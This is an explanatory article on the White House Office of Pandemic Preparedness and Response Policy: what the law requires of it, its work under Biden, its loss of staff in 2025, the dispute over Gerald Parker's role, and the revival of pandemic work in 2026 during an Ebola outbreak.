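# The White House Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy in the second Trump administration

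## What is the White House pandemic office, and what does the law require of it?

The Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy (OPPR) is a small part of the Executive Office of the President, the group of staffs that work directly for the president. Congress created it in December 2022 to advise the president on pandemics and coordinate federal agencies' work on them. It lost most of its staff when the administration changed in January 2025, and the rest had left by the end of June, according to an essay by one of its former leaders in Think Global Health. NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, reported that the office then had no staff until a single official started work there in 2026. That official came on loan in July and received another post on 30 November.

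### Why Congress wanted a permanent office

Before 2022, no statute required the White House to have anyone working on pandemics. Presidents sometimes created such posts at their own discretion, according to *PREVENT Pandemics Act (P.L. 117-328, Division FF, Title II)* (Sekar, 2023), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress. A new president could therefore close a post that a predecessor had created. In 2018 the first Trump administration closed the pandemic unit of the National Security Council (NSC), the president's staff for security policy, and President Biden restored it in 2021, according to the White House's *The Biden-Harris Administration Roadmap for Pandemic Preparedness and Response* (2025). Some experts argued that the unit could have made the early response to COVID-19 faster and more uniform, Stobbe (2025) reported for the Associated Press in *Trump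 promises to change pandemic defenses created by Biden health officials*, but this cannot be tested.

Congress was concerned about more than the missing unit. In a statement quoted by Sekar, the Senate's health committee listed broken supply chains, thin stockpiles, late or scarce tests and outdated data systems. Agencies were also unsure who was in charge of what. During COVID-19, the roles of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), both part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), were unclear. In 2021 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, added HHS's leadership of health emergencies to its list of high-risk problems. A coordinator above the departments is better suited to addressing problems of leadership and unclear roles than supply shortages.

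Senators Patty Murray, a Democrat, and Richard Burr, a Republican, wrote the PREVENT Pandemics Act, which became law on 29 December 2022 as part of a larger spending act, Public Law 117-328.

### The text of section 2104

Section 2104 of that act, codified in the U.S. Code under the title *Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy*, establishes the office and requires it to have a director appointed by the president. The section doesn't require Senate approval or set a deadline for the appointment. The president may add up to two associate directors.

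The director's primary function is to advise within the Executive Office of the President on pandemics and other biological threats to national security, and to support coordination across the government. The law also sets out a long list of mandatory duties. The director is the president's principal adviser on pandemic preparedness and response. The director coordinates federal work by giving agency heads "strategic direction", helping to settle who is responsible for what, and leading on the National Biodefense Strategy, the government's overall plan against biological threats. The director oversees coordination of medical supplies during a response, and also oversees how agencies coordinate the research, manufacture and purchase of medical countermeasures, meaning the vaccines, treatments and tests for such an emergency. The director also oversees drills and agencies' follow-up reports,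 and must ensure that agencies act on the findings "to the maximum extent feasible".

The director must also lead a working group of departments, including HHS, Defense and Homeland Security, that meets regularly to evaluate the country's preparedness. Section 2104 amended the National Security Council's statute, in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title, to make the director a member by law, listed with the vice president and the secretaries of State, Defense, Energy and the Treasury.

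Some of the duties carry dates:

| Duty of the director | When | For whom |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Review federal strategies, policies and after-action reports for gaps | By 29 December 2023 | Feeds into the report below |
| Report on threats, federal roles, the review's findings and plans to act on them | By 29 June 2024, then every two years | The president and two committees of Congress, one in each chamber |
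| Outlook report on problems that need attention in the next five years | Within the first year of operation, with a revision at least every five years | The president, and the public "to the extent practicable" |
| Appoint a liaison to industry | Within 10 days of the start of a federal response to a pandemic or similar threat | Affected industries |

For staff, the section uses "may" instead of "shall". The director may appoint "not more than 25 individuals", with no minimum, and that limit does not cover the president's own appointees. The director may also borrow employees from other agencies on a detail, or temporary loan, if the head of the agency agrees. Agencies are "authorized" to give the director information but have no express duty to do so, and the section sets no penalty for ignoring the director's strategic direction.

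The law assigns nearly every duty to the director personally, not to the president. It was therefore written as if there would be a director, but it sets no deadline for filling the post and makes no provision for the work if the post is vacant. Much of the later dispute over whether the administration was obeying the law concerns these omissions.

The section also provides no funding, though it sets pay rates and allows the office to reimburse other agencies for services. Sekar notes that the whole act "does not appropriate any funds". The office started with $250,000 transferred from an account for unanticipated needs, according to the Executive Office of the President's *Congressional Budget Submission Fiscal Year 2025*. It spent $37,000 of that in fiscal 2023 and had the remaining $213,000 for fiscal 2024, with one full-time position in its own budget each year. For fiscal 2025, the White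 House asked Congress for $6.2 million and 27 positions.

Congress never appropriated the money for the office. Paul Friedrichs, its first director, told Goodman that this was because the government was running on stopgap budgets (*As bird flu continues to spread, Trump administration sidelines key pandemic preparedness*, CNN, March 2025). The office instead relied on staff lent by other agencies, which went on paying their salaries. A Biden administration official told TIME in January 2025 that the office had cost about $2 million to run the previous year. That was several times the sum in its own budget, and the borrowed staff probably explain the difference. The arrangement also made the office easy to empty, since most of the staff had another agency to go back to.

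### The NSC directorate and ASPR

News reports have often confused OPPR with two other bodies.

The NSC biosecurity directorate is a unit of the National Security Council's staff. The name "National Security Council" covers both the staff and the council of senior officials they serve, on which OPPR's director has a seat. Under the U.S. Code, the staff perform whatever duties the president prescribes, and the Council's statute does not mention a biosecurity unit, so a president can rename, shrink or close one without asking Congress. The directorate was called Global Health Security and Biodefense under Biden and Biosecurity and Pandemic Response in 2025.

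Friedrichs, a physician and retired Air Force major general, was running the NSC directorate in July 2023 when the White House (2023) announced that he would become OPPR's first director on 7 August. Raj Panjabi, who had also held the senior NSC post, told Goodman that the two offices worked closely together, with the NSC handling global threats and OPPR domestic ones. They divided the work this way in practice, but section 2104 also makes the OPPR director an adviser on international cooperation.

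Murray thinks it matters whether OPPR or the NSC does the work. She told Goodman that OPPR is "a separate, distinct office for a reason" and was meant to report to Congress. OPPR is also more open, since Goodman reported that people could request its records, whereas the Presidential Records Act protects the NSC's from disclosure. The Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat*, a 2026 article from a Washington think tank, argues that a separate office cut pandemic preparedness off from the rest of biodefense, which the NSC already handled, though it also calls the later staff cuts a cause for concern. Panjabi saw merit in using the NSC too, because it has a stronger process for making policy and access to computer systems that outsiders lack. These are real advantages, but the president can dissolve an NSC unit at will, so it cannot provide the permanence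 that Congress wanted in 2022.

ASPR is an operating agency inside HHS, not a White House office. Its head is a Senate-confirmed assistant secretary who reports to and advises the health secretary, while OPPR's director advises the president. ASPR maintains the Strategic National Stockpile of emergency medicines and equipment, develops and buys countermeasures, and can deploy medical personnel. OPPR has no stockpile or field staff. Under the U.S. Code's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise*, the head of ASPR and the director of OPPR together chair the body of that name, through which agencies coordinate their work on vaccines and treatments.

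### What the office did under Biden

OPPR took over the work of the White House's COVID-19 and mpox teams in August 2023. According to TIME, it had 18 people by January 2025, 14 of them career staff. Most of what is known about its work comes from the Biden White House and the people who ran the office. They had reason to present it favorably, and they often describe the whole government's efforts without specifying OPPR's share.

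In 2024 a second type of mpox, clade I, began to spread internationally. The White House pledged at least $500 million and up to a million vaccine doses to African countries, and expanded wastewater testing in the United States to detect the virus early. In September Rwanda announced an outbreak of Marburg virus, a relative of Ebola. Within eight days of learning of the outbreak, the United States and its partners had sent experimental vaccine for health workers at high risk. The death rate was 22%, low for Marburg, and Rwanda declared the outbreak over on 20 December. OPPR's former leader wrote in Think Global Health that the office led the domestic side of both responses, preparing for cases that might reach the United States.

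OPPR also did slower work, according to the same essay. It mapped the government's investments in medical countermeasures to find out what the country had and lacked, and the author credits this with shifting federal research money toward threats such as bird flu. It also set up the Bio-5 Alliance, a partnership with allied governments and industry to protect the supply of critical drugs. The White House roadmap names the European Union, South Korea, Japan and India as partners in work of this kind.

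Bird flu is the best-documented example of what this coordination involves. In late March 2024, officials confirmed that the H5N1 virus had reached American dairy cattle. Several agencies shared responsibility for the response. The Department of Agriculture oversees cows and farms, the CDC handles human infections, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates milk safety, and ASPR manages stockpiled drugs. The White House says officials from these agencies were meeting within 24 hours of the first confirmed case.

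Friedrichs told Goodman that he hosted regular calls for them, which the National Institutes of Health and the health secretary's office also joined. The calls were daily at first, then three times a week, and weekly by the end of the administration. Their purpose was to have everyone work from "a shared set of facts" and know the reasons for one another's decisions.

The agencies did the rest of the work. The Department of Agriculture ordered tests for lactating cows that moved between states. In October 2024, it announced a national milk testing program, which 28 states had joined by January. The FDA checked that pasteurization killed the virus. HHS sent protective equipment for farm workers, and the government prepared nearly five million vaccine doses and aimed to have ten million by the end of March 2025. OPPR worked with states on the milk testing and oversaw the payments for vaccine,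 according to TIME.

OPPR's role is easily confused with that of the rest of the administration. The office had $250,000 of its own and could help decide how departments used their money. It could not have spent the $2.8 billion that Goodman, citing Friedrichs, attributes to it for compensation for dairy farmers, milk testing and other measures. The White House roadmap gives nearly the same figure for what the whole administration had devoted to bird flu since 2022, a year before OPPR opened.

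Good coordination does not guarantee an adequate response. Jennifer Nuzzo, who directs the Pandemic Center at Brown University, told Stobbe in January 2025 that outside experts were frustrated and thought the government had been "under-reacting" to bird flu. By then at least 66 people in the United States had caught the virus and one had died.

### The response playbook

The office's other main product was a set of plans for its successors, the Playbook for Biological Incident Response. Friedrichs told Goodman that OPPR drew it up from the lessons of earlier outbreaks across many agencies. The playbook itself is an internal document of nearly 300 pages, but the White House published an outline. It covers natural outbreaks, accidents and deliberate attacks, in three steps:

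1. Within 24 hours of word of a serious biological threat, the NSC calls the agencies together to share and assess what they know. FEMA's *Examples of National-Level Notification Modalities*, a guide from the federal disaster agency, describes this as a standard procedure by which NSC staff convene agencies, so that they can quickly reach a common understanding and act together.
2. If the threat poses a significant risk to the country, the agencies set up a joint structure to run the response within 24 to 48 hours. The playbook assigns the lead and supporting roles in advance, so that nobody has to argue about them during an emergency.
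3. The agencies carry out the response under White House leadership, with detailed annexes for situations that commonly arise.

The Biden administration rehearsed these steps several times, including in its last weeks, and gave every department a final copy of the plan. The plan still needs NSC staff to make the call in its first step and someone in the White House to lead in its third.

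## How did the office lose its staff in 2025, and what job did Gerald Parker hold?

Many of the staff who left OPPR around the inauguration on 20 January 2025 were due to leave anyway, because they were political appointees or on loan from other agencies. The administration did not replace them or the people who left over the next five months. In February, news reports named Gerald Parker, a biosecurity expert, as the office's new head, but he almost certainly never held that job.

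### The campaign threat and the January departures

In April 2024, months before the election, an interviewer for TIME (2024) asked Trump whether he would disband the office, as he had disbanded the NSC's pandemic unit in 2018. "I probably would," Trump said, calling the office "a way of giving out pork". He argued that nobody can predict when a pandemic will come, that much of the equipment the government buys is obsolete by then, and that the right medicines depend on the strain. He thought it was better to mobilize once a threat appeared, and said the government would still be "watching out for it all the time". Panjabi, the former NSC official, told TIME that closing OPPR would leave Americans "deeply unprepared".

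Much of Trump's argument was about stockpiles, which are ASPR's responsibility, not OPPR's. A few days before the inauguration, TIME pointed out that he could not abolish OPPR on his own but could get much the same result by denying it resources and naming no senior leaders.

By then the staff were already leaving. Two Biden administration officials told TIME that more than half of the office's 18 people would be gone by Inauguration Day. Friedrichs and his deputy, Nikki Romanik, were leaving because they were political appointees, who normally make way for a new president's choices. Several of the 14 career staff were returning to the agencies that had lent them because, according to TIME, their assignments were temporary. Trump's threat may also have discouraged some of them from staying longer.

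The new administration did control who would replace them. On its first day, Trump signed the White House memorandum *Organization of the National Security Council and Subcommittees* (2025), which listed the director of OPPR among the members whom the NSC's statute already requires. The listing is therefore little evidence that Trump planned to fill the post. The transition team had not answered TIME's questions about his plans.

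### How many people left, and when

Published figures for the office's size under Biden range from 15 to more than 20 people. NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely* (July 2026) gives the figure of 15. *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026), a Washington Post report that The Philadelphia Inquirer carried, gives a figure of up to 30, but that counts everyone in the White House who worked on biological security.

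| Staff | When | Source | What the figure may cover |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | Peak in 2024 | NOTUS | Possibly career staff only |
| 18 | Mid-January 2025 | TIME | The whole office, 14 of them career staff |
| About 20 | Before 20 January 2025 | Goodman | Probably a rounded total |
| More than 20 | Under Biden | Think Global Health | Possibly everyone who served, including people who had already left |
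| Up to 30 | End of Biden's term | The Philadelphia Inquirer | Biosecurity staff across the White House, probably including the NSC directorate |
| 6 | Start of Trump's term | Think Global Health | The OPPR staff whom Trump inherited |
| 1 | March 2025 | Goodman | The last person at OPPR |
| 0 | End of June 2025 | Think Global Health | OPPR only |

TIME's figure of 18 staff is the best one for the end of the Biden administration, because it refers to a particular week and includes a breakdown. NOTUS's figure of 15 cannot be the peak of the same count, because it is lower. It may leave out political appointees, since it is close to the 14 career staff that TIME reported.

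If the office had 18 people in mid-January and Trump inherited six, 12 left around the handover, which is consistent with TIME's "more than half". Five more had left by March, and the last had left by the end of June. These counts come from different sources, so the arithmetic is approximate, but it suggests that about two thirds of the loss came with the change of administration. A new president could have replaced those who left within months by appointing a director and borrowing another set of staff, but Trump's administration did neither in the first half of 2025.

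The sources also differ on whether the staff left or the White House pushed them out. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the White House "removed" all of them. Friedrichs told Goodman in March 2025 that nearly all had moved on to other opportunities, and NOTUS and the former leader who wrote in Think Global Health also describe them as leaving. None of these accounts names anyone the White House dismissed from OPPR, but letting a borrowed employee's loan lapse has much the same effect as a dismissal.

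### The welcome for Parker

On 6 February 2025, CBS News' *Trump taps Gerald Parker to be new head of pandemic office* (2025) reported that Trump had selected Parker to run the office, citing two U.S. officials. Bloomberg reported the same that day from "people familiar with the matter", according to a summary in KFF Health News' *Pandemic Response Unit Will Be Led By Bird Flu Expert Gerald Parker* (2025). The White House made no announcement.

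Parker was well qualified for either job that reporters later said he held. He is a veterinarian with a doctorate who served 26 years in the military and commanded the Army's infectious disease research institute, according to High Plains Journal's *Texas A&M veterinarian named head of Trump pandemic office*. He then worked under presidents of both parties at the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and HHS, where he was the second-ranking official for preparedness and response. At Texas A&M University he was associate dean for Global One Health, a field that studies how human, animal and environmental health affect one another. He had recently led the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which was drafting recommendations on research that could create riskier pathogens.

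Gerald Parker, a veterinarian who knew the federal government, was an obvious choice while bird flu was spreading through dairy herds and poultry flocks. Ashish Jha, who had coordinated Biden's COVID-19 response, told CBS News that he had been very critical of many of Trump's appointments but that this was "a very good choice". Jha had consulted Parker many times and called him "deeply knowledgeable, serious, not particularly partisan". He thought the appointment signaled that the White House would take biological threats seriously. Infectious disease experts felt "palpable relief", according to STAT's investigation *Top White House pandemic preparedness official resigns*, published on 30 July 2025.

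CBS News took the choice of Parker as a sign that Trump did not intend to abolish OPPR. But it also reported that some of Trump's advisers had suggested moving the office into the NSC, and that a serving health official doubted Parker would have enough staff. Events over the next six months supported these warnings more than the general relief at his selection.

### One person left in March

By March the office was nearly empty. Goodman reported for CNN that only one staff member would remain that week, and a source could not say who supervised that person. The White House had taken OPPR's pages off its website. A source who had worked in the Biden White House said the office existed "in name only".

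Friedrichs told Goodman that he had not been able to meet Parker since the appointment or hand over OPPR's work. Friedrichs had left written plans, including the response playbook, but nobody had briefed Parker on them in person. A source said Parker had been attending meetings on the bird flu response.

The bird flu response continued with less coordination. Agencies had held weekly calls at the end of Biden's term but were now meeting about twice a month, and Goodman could not establish which ones took part. HHS had held no news briefing on bird flu since Trump took office. Priorities had also changed. In February the Department of Agriculture announced a $1 billion plan whose aims included affordable eggs, whereas OPPR had concentrated on tracking infections and preparing for a virus that could spread easily between people. One expert told Goodman that the supply chain, vaccine and public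 messaging specialists OPPR had gathered to prepare for such a virus were all gone.

Panjabi, who had warned the year before against closing OPPR, told Goodman it was good that the work was now with "one person, in one office", though his approval assumed that the office would function.

### Director of OPPR or senior director at the NSC?

Goodman reported that Parker's title was senior director for biosecurity and pandemic response, which differs from the title in the February stories. The person with that title heads the NSC biosecurity directorate, not OPPR. The White House press office did not answer CNN's questions about Parker's role or title, or whether his office had a budget or staff.

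Sources continued to give Parker the old title. KFF, a health policy research organization, listed him as director of OPPR as of 2 May 2025. After Parker resigned, Laub introduced him as the departing head of OPPR in the MedPage Today interview *A White House Pandemic Office Is Being Sidelined. Here's Why That Matters*. In July 2026, NOTUS still described him as the Trump administration's appointee to lead the office.

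Katherine Eban's investigation for STAT contradicted all of this. *Federal Infrastructure Devoid of Pandemic Preparedness as We Choke Our Basic Research*, a newsletter post by hogvet51, reproduces long extracts from it. Officials told Eban, on condition of anonymity, that Parker "was never actually appointed the formal head" of OPPR and had instead run the NSC directorate, and that the White House had never corrected the earlier reports. The former OPPR leader who wrote in Think Global Health gives the same account and attributes the OPPR title to confusion in the media.

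The evidence for Parker's NSC title is much stronger than the evidence for the OPPR title. CBS and Bloomberg relied on unnamed people and reported that he had been chosen for the OPPR job, not that he had been appointed. Their sources may have confused the two posts, or the White House may have planned to give Parker the OPPR job but never done so. The Think Global Health essay fits the second explanation better, since it says the appointment "never came to fruition", but it gives no details. Later reports add little because KFF and NOTUS give no basis for the OPPR title, and Laub cites STAT, which had reported the opposite.

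The best evidence is the author note on Parker's January 2026 opinion article in the Washington Examiner, *Why biodefense must be a national security priority*. The note describes him as a former special assistant to Trump and "former Senior Director for Biosecurity and Pandemic Response", and does not mention OPPR. A former director of a White House office created by Congress would have had little reason to leave that out. The note also avoids the main weaknesses of the other evidence, since it is neither anonymous nor written by a critic of the administration.

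The mistake was easy to make because people loosely describe both the council's members and its staff as being "on" the NSC, and there was no Senate confirmation to settle which job Parker held. Parker had also inherited some of OPPR's work as the office shrank, and he supervised a staff member, according to officials cited by STAT. NOTUS reported that the response playbook went to the NSC too. Murray described the change to CNN as moving OPPR into the NSC.

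Parker was the closest OPPR had to a leader in the first half of 2025, but he was not its director, so he lacked the director's legal power to appoint and borrow staff. A senior director at the NSC depends on the White House for staff. The uncorrected title also made the vacant director's post look filled, which probably delayed public attention to it.

### The resignation in July

Parker resigned in July 2025 after roughly six months. Eban wrote that he had left the week before her report, which would put his departure in the second half of the month. According to her summary, quoted by hogvet51, the White House had for months stymied his efforts to hire for the NSC directorate. By the end he had no dedicated administrative staff and could not bring in more officials. A person familiar with the situation said Parker "was sitting next to the light tower when it's off."

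These obstacles concern the NSC directorate, not OPPR, which had already lost its last employee. According to Think Global Health, Parker had inherited a small team from the Biden administration, but its members gradually left too.

The whole NSC was shrinking at the time. On 1 May Trump removed the national security adviser, Mike Waltz, and his deputy. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, describes their removal as the last step in a purge that removed dozens of career staff from the NSC and left some senior directors without staff. Three weeks later, a White House official described a restructuring that could cut the NSC in half, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Downsizes National Security Council in Latest Staff Cuts* (2025). Parker's difficulties may therefore have come as much from the administration's distrust of a large NSC as from any view of pandemic work.

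The White House disputed STAT's report, calling the claim that its biosecurity expertise had diminished "fake news." It said it had moved the biosecurity and pandemic portfolio to the Homeland Security Council, which advises the president on domestic threats. A spokesperson also said that thousands of administration employees work on biosecurity risks, according to the STAT newsletter *Tumult at FDA and the White House pandemic-preparedness office* (Wilkerson, 2025).

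Neither reply answers the report. Under Trump's memorandum of 20 January, a single staff serves both councils. Moving the portfolio could shift control of the agenda from the national security adviser to the homeland security adviser, but it would not by itself add anyone to do the work. Several officials told STAT that the directorate was not staffed or functional, wherever it was placed. As for the thousands of employees, agencies such as the CDC do have many people working on biological threats, but their number does not show that anyone was coordinating them.

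Parker has not publicly endorsed the account from STAT's sources. In his Washington Examiner article, he praises the administration for reorganizing HHS and for making ASPR the "backbone" of biodefense. He asks for a larger stockpile and for Congress to renew the law behind ASPR's work, and warns that preparedness "must not be an afterthought". He does not mention his resignation or White House staffing, but a former Trump official would be unlikely to criticize the White House in a conservative newspaper, so his silence is weak evidence either way. The claim that the White House blocked his hiring rests on anonymous sources, although the wider NSC cuts make it more plausible.

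Parker's departure left both offices without a leader. OPPR had no staff, and STAT's sources said the NSC directorate had one part-time employee. Think Global Health describes both offices as empty, perhaps not counting that employee.

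## Who did the work afterwards, and what was rebuilt in 2026?

For about a year after Parker resigned, OPPR had no staff, and a handful of people on short assignments elsewhere in the White House dealt with biological threats. In July 2026, with Ebola spreading in central Africa, the administration placed one official at OPPR and another at the NSC. Fear that AI could help someone make a pathogen also prompted new activity that summer, mostly policy work and meetings.

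### The year without an office

The fullest account of who was left is a Washington Post report of 17 August 2026, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer. Citing three former officials, it describes a "small revolving cast" of employees. They included a junior fellow with no security clearance, a part-time worker from the research organization RAND, two CIA employees who knew little about biosecurity, and an Air Force doctor who had advised the White House medical office. The former officials said that at times nobody in the White House worked only on biosecurity, and two of them said the NSC's health security unit had also closed. The White House did not address the newspaper's questions about staffing.

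It had already told NOTUS in July, through a spokesperson, that the NSC, the Homeland Security Council and the Domestic Policy Council, which handles the president's domestic agenda, were "together handling pandemic preparedness functions". Both accounts can be true, since a council can be responsible for a subject that hardly anyone on its staff works on. But a former official told NOTUS that when agencies disagree, "somebody needs to break the tie and say who's in charge", and sharing the job among three councils doesn't settle who that is.

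### What experts warned of in 2025

The first test came within two months of Parker's departure, when the Democratic Republic of Congo declared an Ebola outbreak in September 2025. The outbreak had 38 confirmed cases and 31 deaths when NOTUS asked experts about the American response. Friedrichs said the cuts to OPPR and the NSC had left nobody in the White House who could lead a response. John Lowe, who co-leads a national network that prepares American hospitals for diseases like Ebola, said agencies were talking to each other but without the usual structure, and were moving noticeably more slowly than in past outbreaks.

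Friedrichs was defending an office he had built. Lowe had an interest too, because he was in Washington that week to meet congressional staff about the hospital network, whose funding was about to run out. But Lowe also offered an explanation unrelated to the White House. The administration had just dismissed the CDC's director, and several senior CDC officials had resigned in response.

A senior administration official replied that American staff were working "side by side" with Congolese officials in their emergency operations center, but declined to say who in the White House or the wider government was working on the response. Nuzzo, of Brown University, thought the outbreak was unlikely to threaten the United States but saw the missing steps as a "glaring warning sign" for future threats.

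If the experts were right, a larger outbreak would expose slow or confused coordination, and long-term policy would stall because too few people knew how to finish it. Events in 2026 were a harder test of both predictions.

### The 2026 Ebola outbreak

News of a large Ebola outbreak in northeastern Congo broke on 15 May 2026, according to KFF's *Is The U.S. Stepping Up In The Fight Against Ebola?* (2026). Officials had confirmed it late. It already had 246 suspected cases and 65 suspected deaths at confirmation, which a comparison of Ebola responses in Think Global Health describes as five times the size of the West African epidemic when that epidemic became public in March 2014. No vaccine or treatment was readily available for this species of the virus, and the region was at war. By late July the outbreak was on course to become the largest ever recorded, NOTUS reported.

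On 30 May, STAT's *As Ebola outbreak grows, Trump administration veers from previous government playbook* reported that the administration had begun disregarding the Biden-era plans within weeks of taking office. The plans specifically covered Ebola, including how to bring Americans home from an outbreak zone for care. The sources were two former CDC officials who had served under Trump and four people familiar with the plans.

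The administration departed from earlier practice most visibly in its handling of exposed Americans. Peter Stafford, an American surgeon, caught Ebola in Congo. KFF Health News' *Trump Team Denied Ebola-Infected Doctor's Return To US For Treatment, Insiders Say* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that deliberations in the administration delayed his evacuation and that officials eventually sent him to Germany. The White House said it had acted in his best interests. A week later the New York Times reported a plan to send other exposed Americans to Kenya for observation and treatment. KFF Health News' *White House To Set Up Ebola Treatment Facility In Kenya For Americans* (2026) reports that the plan surprised public health experts because the United States has several hospitals equipped for such patients.

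Where to treat patients is a political choice, and the president might have refused to bring them home even if a fully staffed OPPR had recommended it. The delay in Stafford's case is better evidence of a coordination problem, because the playbook was meant partly to keep officials from having to work out such questions while a patient waited. But the delay may have come from disagreement among top officials rather than a shortage of staff.

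The administration had the plans. Friedrichs told NOTUS in 2025 that he took a copy to an exercise for the incoming Cabinet the week before the inauguration, and that everyone attended except Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the future health secretary. By July 2026 one former official thought the White House had "pulled it out", but did not know how closely anyone was following the plans.

HHS and the White House answered the broader charge that cuts had weakened the country's defenses. An HHS spokesperson told Newsweek, in a May article that the Miami Herald carried, that the CDC was "fully equipped to protect Americans". Discussing that spring's cruise ship outbreak of hantavirus, which people usually catch from rodents, Emily Hilliard of HHS said the claim that cuts had imperiled the response or future preparedness was "completely inaccurate", according to POZ, a health magazine. Kush Desai, a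 White House spokesperson, pointed to the aid and equipment sent to central Africa, the airlift of Americans and the restrictions on travel from the region. None of these replies addressed whether officials followed the playbook.

They have some support on speed. KFF's *Comparing U.S. Ebola Outbreak Response Capabilities and Practices Over Time* notes that some observers thought the United States had mobilized quickly compared with earlier Ebola responses. The Think Global Health comparison also found that the government acknowledged the outbreak and promised help soon after the announcement. The prediction of a slow response was therefore only partly right.

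### Separating OPPR from the other cuts

Critics often treat the empty office as one of many cuts, which makes its own effect hard to see. The administration had also closed the United States Agency for International Development (USAID), which had run health programs in Congo. It had cut the CDC's workforce by 10% in February 2025 and withdrawn from the World Health Organization.

If American policy contributed to the late detection of the outbreak, it did so mostly through cuts to foreign aid. Public health experts working in Congo said the cuts had weakened disease detection, public communication and medical stockpiles, according to a STAT report summarized in KFF Health News' *Foreign Aid Cuts Are Hindering Ebola Response, Insiders Say* (2026). American aid to the country fell from $1.4 billion in 2024 to $451 million in 2025, Elizabeth Hoffman of the ONE Campaign, an anti-poverty group,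 told Semafor (*Ebola outbreak prompts scrutiny of Trump cuts*). Representative Frank Pallone, a Democrat, drew "a straight line" from these cuts to the outbreak.

Axios' *Ebola outbreak raises alarms about Trump's global health moves* (2026) reports that Tom Frieden, who ran the CDC during the West African epidemic, called it "simplistic" to blame the administration for the late detection. His caution carries weight because he also pointed to the harm from the loss of USAID, the withdrawal from the World Health Organization and the CDC cuts.

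None of this was OPPR's work. The office ran no programs in Congo, so staffing it would almost certainly not have revealed the outbreak sooner. Its absence could matter later, when the government had to decide who would lead, where infected Americans would go and whether US hospitals were ready. The loss of the NSC directorate that had handled global threats under Biden is also partly to blame for any problems with those decisions. AVAC (2026), an HIV prevention group, summarized STAT's report as saying that firings and dismantled coordination had left the response more fragmented, which describes the combined effect of several losses.

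Domestic outbreaks would be a fairer test of OPPR. NOTUS reports a record measles outbreak and a parasite on lettuce that sickened thousands, and says public health experts criticized the response to major outbreaks as slow or inadequate. But it does not attribute any particular failure to the empty office.

### The overdue rules on gain-of-function research

The second case is gain-of-function research, which covers experiments that may make a pathogen more transmissible or more harmful. Trump signed an executive order restricting it in May 2025. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) promised enforcement that earlier policies had lacked. The order gave the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) deadlines of 90, 120 and 180 days to issue new rules, and the last deadline fell around the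 start of November 2025.

OSTP missed the deadlines. In July 2026 a former official told NOTUS that the rules were unfinished because "the people who work these issues at NSC and OSTP keep turning over". Other former officials said OPPR had helped get policies on biological threats released under Biden.

Bryce Nickels, a Rutgers University geneticist who supports tighter limits on the research, disagreed. He had reviewed draft policies as a contractor for the National Institutes of Health (NIH) until it let him go in August 2025, and he told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the White House to miss its deadline. His account shows that drafts existed early, which counts against the idea that nobody was available to write them. But a draft still has to get through every agency with a stake in it, and staff changes do the most damage at that stage. Nickels was better placed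 to judge the drafts than the negotiations inside the White House.

The former official's complaint was out of date almost immediately. OSTP approved the main policy on 20 July 2026, according to ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), and the administration published it on 28 July, according to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). That was more than eight months after the last of the three deadlines.

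The policy bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and replaces the Biden administration's 2024 rules. It also restricts "international research of concern." Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, explains that the old system relied on a limited list of pathogens, while the new one is based on an experiment's possible consequences. Some scientists told the Washington Post that the policy was vague and could impede legitimate work.

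In 2024 the Biden administration issued rules meant to make companies that sell genetic material screen their buyers, so that nobody could order the parts of a dangerous pathogen unchecked. Trump told officials to revise the rules by August 2025, which matches the order's 90-day deadline. The revision had still not appeared by 17 August 2026, a year late, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. A White House official called the Biden policy inadequate and technically limited, and said the administration was strengthening it.

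The gain-of-function case fits the warnings about long-term policy better than the Ebola case fits the warnings about coordination, because the administration set the gain-of-function priorities and deadlines itself. But it is still weak evidence about OPPR, because the order assigned the work to OSTP, and OSTP finished the main policy only weeks after OPPR got its first official in a year, too soon for that official to have made much difference.

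### Brenner at OPPR and Idowu at the NSC

That official was Sara Brenner, whom the administration chose in early July 2026 to lead OPPR. A White House spokesperson told NOTUS that she was "on detail from HHS", meaning on temporary loan, to help with "the multiple ongoing outbreaks". The Philadelphia Inquirer dates the office's revival to the spring, but July is more likely, because a June copy of KFF's tracker, *Key Global Health Positions and Officials in the U.S. Government*, still listed the director's job as vacant. By August, the tracker named Brenner as director. The White House, however, said only that she was there to lead the office, and whether someone on loan can satisfy the law is a separate question.

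Around the same time, Rachel Idowu, a career CDC epidemiologist who worked on the 2014 Ebola response, returned to the NSC as its director of bioresponse. She did not work at OPPR, although some summaries counted her among its staff. SEJ's *White House’s Pandemic Preparedness Office Has A Remarkably Tiny Team* (2026), an item in a news digest for environmental journalists, says the office had two employees in 2026, but NOTUS makes clear that it had one.

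Brenner is a physician trained in preventive medicine. She advised OSTP on biomedical science and worked on data and testing for the federal COVID-19 response from February 2020 to May 2023, according to ABC News' *What to know about acting FDA Commissioner Dr. Sara Brenner* (2026). She was briefly acting head of the FDA in early 2025 and then its second-ranking official, before becoming a senior counselor to Kennedy in spring 2026.

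Two former officials told NOTUS that Brenner and Idowu were experienced and well placed to strengthen pandemic policy. Bryon Cohen, a former OPPR adviser, called them "very experienced, capable people", and another health official said Idowu could do "the work of two or three". One former official also read Brenner's appointment as a sign that the administration wanted someone it trusted in the job. That trust could help, because a coordinator can do little if the president's advisers don't listen.

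The former officials whom NOTUS quoted discussed Brenner's experience and the administration's trust in her, but not her views on vaccines. Those views matter because OPPR's director oversees how agencies develop and buy vaccines for an emergency. In April 2025 Brenner directed FDA officials to delay a decision on Novavax's COVID-19 vaccine, which the agency approved the next month with added restrictions. She also wrote in a memo that there was no evidence that COVID-19 vaccines benefit anyone under 18, according to *Kennedy appoints ‘MAHA mom’ to top FDA post* from CIDRAP, a University of Minnesota news service on infectious disease.

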